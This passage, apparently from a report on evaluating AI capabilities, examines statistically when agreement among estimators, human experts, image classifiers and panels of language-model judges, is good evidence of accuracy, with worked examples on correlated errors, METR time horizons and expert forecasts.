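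Now suppose that half the time, all three assessors simply repeat one source, such as a widely read blog post, which is itself right 80% of the time. Otherwise they judge separately, as before. Each is still right 80% of the time, so their individual records look the same. The joint results don't:

- all three right: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 65.6%
- all three wrong: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 10.4%

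When the three assessors share errors, they agree in 76% of cases, up from 52% if they were independent, but when they agree they are right 86% of the time, down from 98%. Agreement is therefore more common but weaker evidence that they are right. One assessor alone is right 80% of the time, so agreement from the other two adds 6 percentage points, instead of the 18 it would add if all three were independent.

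Adding more assessors of this kind makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. With ten, it is right only 82% of the time. Ten assessors working independently, each right 80% of the time, will all be right in only about 11% of cases, so if all ten agree, they have probably repeated the blog post. As the panel grows, the reliability of a unanimous verdict falls back towards the blog post's own 80%.

Private first answers, as in Delphi and IDEA, stop assessors from influencing one another but don't prevent shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against concluding from this lack of influence that the answers are statistically independent. People who have never met have still read the same evidence, learned the same methods and worked under the same conditions. These common causes usually push their errors in the same direction.

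Theorists have tried to save Condorcet's result by considering each possible state of the shared evidence separately. Once the evidence is fixed, it can no longer make the votes move together, so the independence assumption becomes plausible again. But in some states the evidence is misleading, so each assessor is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger panel does worse, as in the bottom row of the table. An evaluator can therefore rarely assume both that the assessors are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

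A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. Suppose all assessors read the same file, which points to the right answer in 85% of cases. Each assessor is right 90% of the time when the file is good and 10% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, one assessor is then right 78% of the time, a majority of three 83% and a majority of nine 85%. A majority of a thousand is still right only 85% of the time, because adding assessors doesn't correct a misleading file.

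### Recovering accuracy from agreement alone

If errors are independent, agreement shows how accurate each assessor is, even though nobody knows the right answers. The jury theorem does not use this information.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated observers' error rates for medical records, where observers may record different answers and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their method can start by taking the majority answer as the truth and calculating how often each observer departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem accurate, recalculates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

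For two-way judgements, a pocket calculator is enough. Two assessors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and the errors are independent, then

agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂

Three assessors form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the solution. It is easiest to follow after rearranging the formula:

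2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Each bracket measures one assessor's skill, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of tasks, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of their skills:

- A × B = 0.48
- A × C = 0.32
- B × C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's skill. So A's skill is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, which correspond to error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

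The evaluator needs many tasks for this, because with only 100, an observed agreement rate can easily be off by five percentage points. A's estimated error rate would be 16% if B and C happened to agree on 67% of the tasks, but minus 2% if they agreed on 57%.

However many tasks it uses, the method also can't distinguish error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% from error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, because both sets produce exactly the same agreement. A later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), resolves this by assuming that most of the estimators are better than chance. It also uses logical constraints. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one has made an error. Similar constraints apply to capabilities. A panel contradicts itself if it thinks a model can complete a whole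 project but cannot complete a required step of it.

#### Copies look perfect

Independence is the assumption that matters most. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one language model that is wrong on 30% of tasks. They agree on every task, so all three products are 1, every skill is 1, and the method estimates an error rate of zero for each copy.

A mixed panel is more worrying, because the method overrates the copies and also underrates the independent assessor. Suppose A and B are copies with an error rate of 30%, while C is independent and has an error rate of 10%. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 66% of tasks. The method then gives A and B an error rate of zero and C an error rate of 34%. An evaluator who trusted these figures would drop the most accurate assessor on the panel.

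When errors are related, the last term of the agreement formula becomes 2e₁₂, where e₁₂ is how often both assessors are wrong on the same task. Three assessors then have seven unknown error rates, one for each assessor, each pair and the trio. The evaluator can observe only four agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible, and on two real data sets their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates. In one data set, some classifiers used the spelling of a phrase and others used the words around it, which probably made their errors less related. The method would still fail if the assessors were exact copies of each other, because they would always agree, and the method would conclude that none of them ever errs.

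With a fourth assessor D, the evaluator can partly check for shared errors. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the fact that each pair's figure is a product of one number per classifier in larger groups too. In terms of the skills above, the A–B figure times the C–D figure should equal the A–C figure times the B–D figure. If A and B share a source of error that C and D don't, the two products will differ. If all four share it equally, the products will match, so the evaluator can't detect this error, which is the one that matters most.

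#### What disagreement proves

Disagreement is informative even without these assumptions. If two assessors give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of the tasks, the less accurate of the two must be wrong on at least 10%. If they agree on every task, they could be right about everything or wrong about everything. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build alarms that need no answer key. An alarm goes off when the assessors' answers show that at least one of them must have fallen below a required accuracy, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that they are accurate.

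*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs of AI agents on a benchmark with airline and retail tasks. A language model used as a judge gave the same verdict 96.5% to 99.4% of the time when asked again. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 48.8% to 68.3% of runs, depending on the agent and the type of task. At the low end, they disagreed on 51.2% of runs, so either the judge or the benchmark's scoring must have been wrong on at least a quarter of all runs in that group. Asking the judge again would not have revealed this disagreement.

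### Numerical estimates

For numerical estimates such as time horizons, shared error does further damage, because it also makes the estimators look more certain.

Each estimate can be split into three parts:

estimate = truth + error everyone shares + the estimator's own error

Let s² be the variance of one estimator's total error, and r the correlation between the errors of any two estimators. The shared part then has variance r·s², and the estimator's own part has variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging n estimates divides the second part by n and leaves the first untouched:

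variance of the mean = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. The variance that the evaluator can expect to see among the estimates is only

visible variance = s²(1 − r)

Suppose five people estimate a time horizon. Each has a typical error of 0.5 in log hours, a factor of about 1.6, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.8. The spread among their estimates is 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22. An evaluator who treats the estimates as independent divides this by √5 and gets a standard error of 0.10 for the average. The average's typical error is actually 0.5 × √(0.8 + 0.04) = 0.46.

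If the five estimates average 16 hours, ignoring their shared errors gives a 95% range of about 12 to 21 hours, but the correct range is about 6.5 to 39 hours.

| Correlation of errors | Visible spread | Naive standard error | True error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

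As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, the apparent error of the average falls by more than half, while the real error doubles. In the last row, the five estimates are identical, so the apparent error is zero, but their average is no more accurate than a single estimate.

The evaluator can't work out the correlation from the estimates alone. A visible spread of 0.22 fits independent estimators with a typical error of 0.22, but it fits equally well if the typical error is 0.5 and the correlation 0.8, or if the typical error is 1.0 and the correlation 0.95. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs earlier estimates that were later checked, such as those researchers have for language models answering questions with known answers.

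#### The effective number of estimators

A convenient way to express the damage is to ask how many independent estimators would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine estimators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent estimators of the same quality. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 can't be worth more than two independent estimators.

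So an evaluator can often improve an estimate more by adding a different kind of estimator, even a less accurate one. The average of the five people's estimates above has a true error of 0.46. Adding five more people like them would lower it to 0.45. Adding one outsider with a larger typical error of 0.7, but none of the shared error, would lower it to 0.38 if the evaluator gave the outsider's estimate 30% of the weight. Weighting all six estimates equally would do almost as well, with an error of 0.40.

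How much error estimators share also depends on what they are estimating. Donahue and the consultant were predicting the time horizon that METR would measure for Mythos Preview. A mistake in METR's human task times hardly affects the accuracy of those predictions, because METR's result would contain the same mistake. But if someone treats the predictions as the length of real tasks that the model can do, the mistake becomes an error in both. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that such a mistake could plausibly change horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that is its typical size, and the gap between the two predictions reflects their separate errors, the correlation between their total errors would be about 0.6, and the two predictions would count as about 1.2 independent ones. These figures are rough because two predictions are too few to estimate a spread well, but the pair is clearly weaker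 evidence about real work than about METR's number.

### Uncertainty within and between experts

Estimators can report some of the error that their agreement hides, if the evaluator asks how unsure they are. The law of total variance, which section 3 applied to several fitted curves, works for people too:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance between their central estimates

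*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts. On many questions, each expert gave a median and a range that should contain the outcome half the time. Across all such questions, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them made up 51%.

For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of their medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own range was 9% to 28%. Combining the disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty gave a middle range of about 7% to 35%. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance in forecasts of sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2030, and for 47% in forecasts of self-driving taxi trips.

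An evaluator who published only the spread of the medians would leave out about half the variance and understate the standard deviation by nearly 30%. The combined figures are less reliable at the extremes because the experts gave no values beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues filled in the rest by fitting a smooth curve to each expert's answers.

An expert's own range is also the only place shared error can appear, because shared error doesn't change the distances between experts. Suppose the five estimators in the example know their typical error is 0.5 and report it. The total standard deviation is then about 0.54, which slightly overstates the true error of their average, 0.46, but is much closer than the naive 0.10. So when experts agree closely but each gives a wide range, they may be describing their uncertainty accurately.

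This works only for errors that the experts suspect. On the work-hours question, LEAP showed everyone a historical baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, about twice the baseline. If the low baseline pulled all the forecasts down, the error would not be visible in either the disagreement or the personal ranges.

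When reliable data are missing on the due date of a LEAP question, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panelists for their best estimates at that time and score the earlier forecasts against those. They cite earlier research in which similar expert estimates proved accurate, and the later panel will at least know more than the earlier one. But if both panels share an error, an expert who avoided it would get a worse score for doing so.

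LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts, with differences that were small and rarely statistically significant. All four groups had read the same background material before answering, so it is hard to say how much their agreement counts as independent confirmation.

### When different methods support one another

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* when several methods reach it. In his classic 1981 account, William Wimsatt held that we should trust a result more when we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In a famous example from early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared over a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance. They came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. A flaw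 in the theory behind one estimate would not explain why the others gave nearly the same number, and the agreement persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist.

Wimsatt also described a case in which agreement was misleading. Biologists had published about a dozen mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help a group at a cost to the individual. The models differed in many ways, but nearly all implied that the effect was weak. The biologist Michael Wade then reviewed them and found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, which explains why they agreed.

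Variety is not always better than repetition, though. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show that a second result from the same instrument can sometimes count for more than a result from a different one. Here is a simplified version of their argument with invented numbers. A test has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it gives random answers and says "can" a quarter of the time. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model has the capability is:

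| Evidence | Chance that the model can |
|---|---|
| One "can" | 67% |
| "Can" from two different tests | 80% |
| "Can" twice from one test | 83% |

A test that gave random results would return "can" twice in a row only one time in 16, so the repeated result is evidence that the test is sound. When two different tests are each run only once, the evaluator has less reason to trust either.

This depends on the faulty test making a new random error each time. The language-model judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* repeated its verdicts at least 96.5% of the time, whether or not they were right. If a faulty test always repeats its first answer, the second "can" adds no evidence and the chance stays at 67%. Asking the same AI judge again mainly tests its consistency, so Wimsatt's preference for variety mostly holds for AI judges.

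Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more basic objection in 1993, in reply to the ecologist Richard Levins. Levins had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that biologists could trust a conclusion shared by several simplified models. Orzack and Sober argued that if one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But if all of them are false, their agreement may reflect only a shared false assumption. They also asked what it could mean for two models to be independent, since rival models of the same thing cannot both be true.

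This seems right as an argument against treating robustness as proof. Robustness can still show which assumptions a conclusion does not depend on. METR found that other plausible curves lowered its 50% horizons by up to 35%. That would reduce an estimate of 16 hours to about 10, so a claim of "more than 8 hours" would hold under any of these curves. However, all those curves used the same tasks, and METR thinks the choice of tasks could change the estimates by a factor of two, an uncertainty that trying more curves would not reduce.

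So before counting estimators, an evaluator should list what they have in common and look for an estimate that lacks it:

| What the estimators share | An estimate that could expose an error in it |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks and human times | Success rates on a company's own projects |
| Published benchmark scores | A small private test |
| One language model as judge | A person grading a random sample |
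| A briefing with a baseline figure | Forecasts from people who have not seen it |
| An assumed curve | Results on longer tasks |

Even estimates with nothing in common can be wrong in the same direction. Timed and guessed task lengths are probably both too short, for different reasons, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is long enough.

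## Whether agreement has gone with accuracy

Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when estimators share more of their errors. Researchers could check this in cases where the right answers later became known. Agreement tracked accuracy best among image classifiers and much less well among panels of language models. Human experts have agreed on estimates that were too high and on others that were too low.

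### Classifiers that disagree as often as they err

Suppose someone trains a neural network twice on the same labelled images, changing only a random element such as their order. The two resulting networks will label some new images differently. If each is wrong on 10% of the new images, they could disagree on between 0% (if they always make the same mistakes) and about 20% (if they are never wrong on the same image). Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that the disagreement rate was usually close to the error rate. An evaluator could therefore use the disagreement rate to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled images.

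The true error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement when the two networks were trained on the same images, and 0.9 to 1 times when they were trained on separate images. Error and disagreement matched only slightly less closely for networks that were trained on just 2,000 images and were wrong about half the time.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration across all the networks that the same training could produce. Take all the images that 70% of those networks would label "cat" and 30% "dog". If the collection is calibrated, 70% of these images are cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and two randomly chosen networks disagree at the same rate. If only half the images are cats, the error rises to 50% while the disagreement stays at 42%. If every network labels every image "cat", there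 is no disagreement, however many of the images are dogs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. An evaluator can check whether the networks are calibrated on new images only by using labels for those images, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on familiar kinds of image. In their own tests, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks that had first learned from a large general image collection, the rule roughly held in nine of the 12 combinations. It failed in the others, such as photographs to sketches, and an evaluator would have needed labels to discover this.

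Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a partial way around this. They assume that the evaluator has many networks, an old set of labelled images and a new set without labels. For each pair of networks, the evaluator measures agreement on both sets and fits a line through the results. The same line then converts each network's known accuracy on the old images into an estimate for the new ones:

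Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here a and b come from the agreement rates, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the ends of the scale much as a logit does. On CIFAR-10.1, a new version of a popular image test, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. These values give an estimated accuracy of 70% on the new test for a network with 80% accuracy on the original. A line fitted to the networks' real accuracies gives 69%.

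A refined version of this method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight data sets where the agreement rates lay close to a line. Its average error was about 5 points on two data sets where they did not, one of cancer tissue images and one of wildlife camera photographs. Treating raw agreement as accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points across all ten.

The evaluator needs no new labels to see whether the agreement rates form a line, so the method gives some warning of when it will fail. But nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide. They don't coincide for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, so it would be rash to assume they do for language models doing open-ended work.

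#### Language models without an answer key

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 12 ways of estimating a language model's accuracy without labels for the test. None of the 12 methods compares one model's answers with another's, so their benchmark, AEBench, does not show whether agreement between models goes with accuracy. They considered it impractical to build several language models for such a comparison.

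AEBench is relevant to the calibration that Jiang and colleagues' method needs. The simplest approach, which uses the model's average confidence in its answers as an estimate of its accuracy, was off by an average of 29 percentage points across ten data sets. A standard correction for overconfidence also did badly. The best simple method was to assume that the model would do as well as it had on similar labelled data. Methods that used labelled data to learn how the model's uncertainty was related to its accuracy did best overall.

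Kirsch and Gal showed that the expected disagreement between networks is the collection's own prediction of how often it will be wrong. A model that is overconfident by 29 points is therefore poorly suited to a method that relies on such predictions. This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from one small model, Llama 3 8B. Also, on three of the data sets, the "confidence" was a rescaled score for a whole passage of text, which is not really a probability of being right.

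### Language models that make the same mistakes

Evaluators today are more likely to query language models from several companies than to train one network several times. Those models are trained on much of the same internet text, so they may be less independent than they seem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

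| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors after allowing for company and architecture. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

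Links between models are not always visible either. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A panel that included both would have had one fewer independent opinion than it appeared to have.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

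Researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because models were only slightly more similar on hard questions than on easy ones.

Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the tests. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, strong models will tend to give the same true answers to those questions and all be marked wrong. These questions would make up almost a third of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, but only about 6% of those of a model that scores 50%. Shared errors would then seem to grow with capability even if the models' real mistakes were unrelated. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since HELM and Hugging Face models agreed too often at nearly every level of accuracy, but it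 makes the size of the trend uncertain.

When models all get a question wrong, they don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions in a large test that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer. On others, the most popular wrong answer attracted little more than the 23% of models expected by chance. An evaluator could have spotted trouble on those questions from the disagreement alone.

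These findings concern models from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work does not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Panels of AI judges

Evaluators often use language models to grade answers that have no simple key, and they use several in the hope that the models' errors will offset one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

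All nine judges were right on 290 of the roughly 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They shared a bias toward seeing contradictions that weren't there, which made up about half the mistakes on those 51 items.

Yet the panel's agreement was still evidence of accuracy. If the judges' errors had been independent, most items would have had two to four wrong judges, which implies that a typical judge was wrong about a third of the time. Even if the judges gave the same wrong label on all 51 items, a unanimous verdict was right 290 times out of 341, or 85%. Agreement therefore raised the chance of being right from about 67% to at least 85%, though an evaluator who assumed independence would have expected more than 99%.

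*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent would make the standard error of the average vote about 40% too small. Judges from different model families, with different prompts or from different training runs, still shared errors. On one data set, judges from the same family had clearly more in common than judges from different families, but the ten were still worth only 3.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore worthwhile, but it does not make their errors independent.

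A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote count does not show which one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median grade of several judges was not clearly better than the best single judge's grade on any of seven sets of grades.

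These comparisons are a little unfair to the panels, because identifying the best member required knowing the right answers. An evaluator without an answer key might pick a bad judge, and a panel at least protects against that. But if the evaluator knows enough answers to identify a much better judge, it makes sense to give that judge more weight.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a specialised decision model, alongside ordinary language models. On 83 items where Jev was confident but disagreed with the label, the median of three language models matched Jev's answer 82 times. If the labels were right, Jev and the language models made almost all the same errors on these items, despite being different kinds of model. Some of the labels may be wrong, in which case the judges were more accurate than their scores suggest. Someone would have to look at the 82 items to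 find out.

Shared errors can also distort a judge's estimate of another model's capability. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Judges underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong when they would have answered differently. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, one of Alibaba's Qwen models graded a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Meta's model scored 51%.

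Across nine AI judges, Goel and colleagues found that models more similar to the judge got higher grades, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. A high grade from an AI judge may therefore partly reflect the model's similarity to the judge. Adding more similar judges makes the grade look better supported without removing the bias.

### Human experts who were wrong together

In a trial published in July 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects that they knew well. It randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves had predicted how the tools would change the time that the work took:

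| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The two groups of experts came from different fields, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point. They expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take about 61 or 62 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 119 minutes. The trial was small, and its 95% interval ran from 2% more time to 39% more, but that interval still excludes all the predictions.

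Even after finishing the work, the programmers thought that AI had saved them time, so the shared error can't have come only from reading the same optimistic articles. Perhaps waiting for an AI to write code feels easier than writing it yourself, and people mistake less effort for less time.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so the true time saving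 may have been larger.

METR later revised its view, saying that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though its data could not show by how much. The original predictions were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025. The case shows that a consensus can be wrong about one generation of models and roughly right about the next without anybody changing their mind.

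On test scores, experts have instead underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' estimate was further off.

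The institute's later LEAP panel gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. A model has since scored 33%. The test's problems change over time and may have become easier or harder since the forecast, so the miss could be smaller or larger than it looks. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

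A few resolved questions can't establish how often expert consensus is wrong, especially since people remember the surprising ones. But they do rule out a simple correction, such as doubling every estimate. An evaluator who did that because experts had been too cautious in the mathematics forecasts would have done even worse in METR's trial. The experts underestimated what models could do on tests and overestimated how much that would help skilled people with their own work. A panel asked about a dangerous capability might make both errors at once, since the answer depends on both what the model knows and how much people can do with it.

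### Two measures that sped up together

Measures of capability can agree with each other, as people can, and two of them show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In METR's January 2026 figures, time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

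One view is that these results corroborate each other, because a mistake in METR's figures for how long tasks take people would not make models seem to improve faster at mathematics. The faster improvement also has a likely cause, since companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024.

The other view is that both measures could have accelerated for a reason that has little to do with general progress. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers also produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI measures capability through the benchmarks it contains, so if more of them test reasoning, a model that has improved mainly at reasoning will seem to have made more general progress. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones.

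METR's tasks also differ in kind. The shortest are single steps that take a person seconds, while the longer ones require many steps. A small gain in reliability on each step makes a large difference over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row 36% of the time, and at 97% that rises to 54%. Steady improvement in reliability could therefore look like a sudden jump once models had moved past the single-step tasks.

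The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks gives this some support. The best models crossed it between early 2023 and the end of 2024, so some of the growth in their horizons required little gain in ability. But the horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 100 days. Nguyen and Fithian found no flat stretch in that range, so an artefact at the short end of the scale can't explain the later growth.

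The two measures are also not fully independent. Both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's horizons count towards the ECI. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason for caution in *AI Cartography*. They analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and tried several ways of explaining them by general and specific abilities. In every case, answers to some questions remained related in ways that the abilities did not explain. Many of the models were also variants of a few originals, so they provided much less information than 4,000 independent models would have.

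Epoch's own checks found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML. On balance, the agreement between the ECI and time horizons is good evidence that models began improving faster at long, checkable problems in mathematics and software. It is much weaker evidence that they began improving faster at everything, because neither measure covers much work that a computer can't mark. Results from before and after 2024 on a fixed set of such work would help settle the dispute.

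### Weather and economics

Since 1992, the main European and American weather centres have run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters have more confidence in the result when the runs agree closely. In a well-designed system, the typical distance between the runs and their average matches the typical error of that average.

The runs in the early systems were too close together, partly because they shared the same flaws in the weather model. Meteorologists could see this because they can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. They have since varied the model itself as well as the starting conditions, and they statistically widen the spread of the runs where past errors show that it is too narrow.

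Even in a perfect system, agreement only roughly indicates how accurate a single forecast will be. Suppose the typical error is 1 degree on half of all days and 2 degrees on the other half, and the spread always shows which kind of day it is. The correlation between the spread and the size of the actual error is still only about 0.39, because the error can be small by chance on a day when the typical error is large. Whitaker and Loughe made this point in 1998, and added that the spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small.

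Economists have had less success using disagreement among forecasters to measure uncertainty. Some surveys ask professional forecasters for a probability distribution as well as a single number, so researchers can compare disagreement with the uncertainty each forecaster reports. Zarnowitz and Lambros found in 1987 that disagreement tended to understate that uncertainty. Rich and Tracy found little evidence in 2010 that disagreement was a useful substitute for it.

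Lahiri and Sheng offered an explanation the same year. They showed that a forecaster's uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the uncertainty about shocks that will affect everyone's forecast. Disagreement is a fair guide to uncertainty in calm periods, when common shocks are small, but before a financial crisis forecasters can agree closely and all be wrong.

AI forecasting has shocks of this kind too. When reasoning models arrived, forecasts based on the size of training runs all became too low at once. No one could have predicted this from how closely those forecasts agreed.

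### When agreement was informative

Agreement was most useful where someone had already compared it with the right answers on similar cases. Baek and colleagues had labelled old images, and meteorologists have a long record of forecasts and outcomes, so both could estimate how much accuracy to expect from a given amount of agreement. Raw agreement rates gave worse estimates even for image classifiers.

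Agreement was also a better sign of accuracy when the estimators made many mistakes they didn't share. Who built the estimators was a poor guide to this. Two runs of one image network, trained on the same pictures, disagreed nearly as often as they erred. Language models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement was more useful for comparing the accuracy of different cases than for judging how accurate any one of them was. When the nine judges were unanimous, their verdicts were more reliable than a typical judge's, but far less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made errors independently. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found that disagreement between methods helped identify which benchmark predictions would have the largest errors. An evaluator with limited time for direct tests should therefore start with the capabilities on which the estimates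 differ most, but also test a few on which they agree, since only those tests can reveal an error that all the estimates share.

An evaluator can use past models to test whether a panel's estimates are more accurate when its members agree. Suppose a panel estimated the time horizons of 20 models before METR measured them. If its average estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.3 for the ten models on which it agreed most closely, and by a factor of 1.9 for the other ten, close agreement would be some evidence of accuracy for that panel. If the estimates for both groups were typically off by a factor of 1.6, the panel's agreement would be no guide to its accuracy.

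Even if estimators have usually been accurate when they agreed, that can stop being true when something changes for all of them at once, as when classifiers trained on photographs had to label sketches. This is a particular problem for estimates of the strongest AI models, because evaluators most need these estimates when a model is unlike earlier ones.

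## Estimates that rest on selected or withheld evidence

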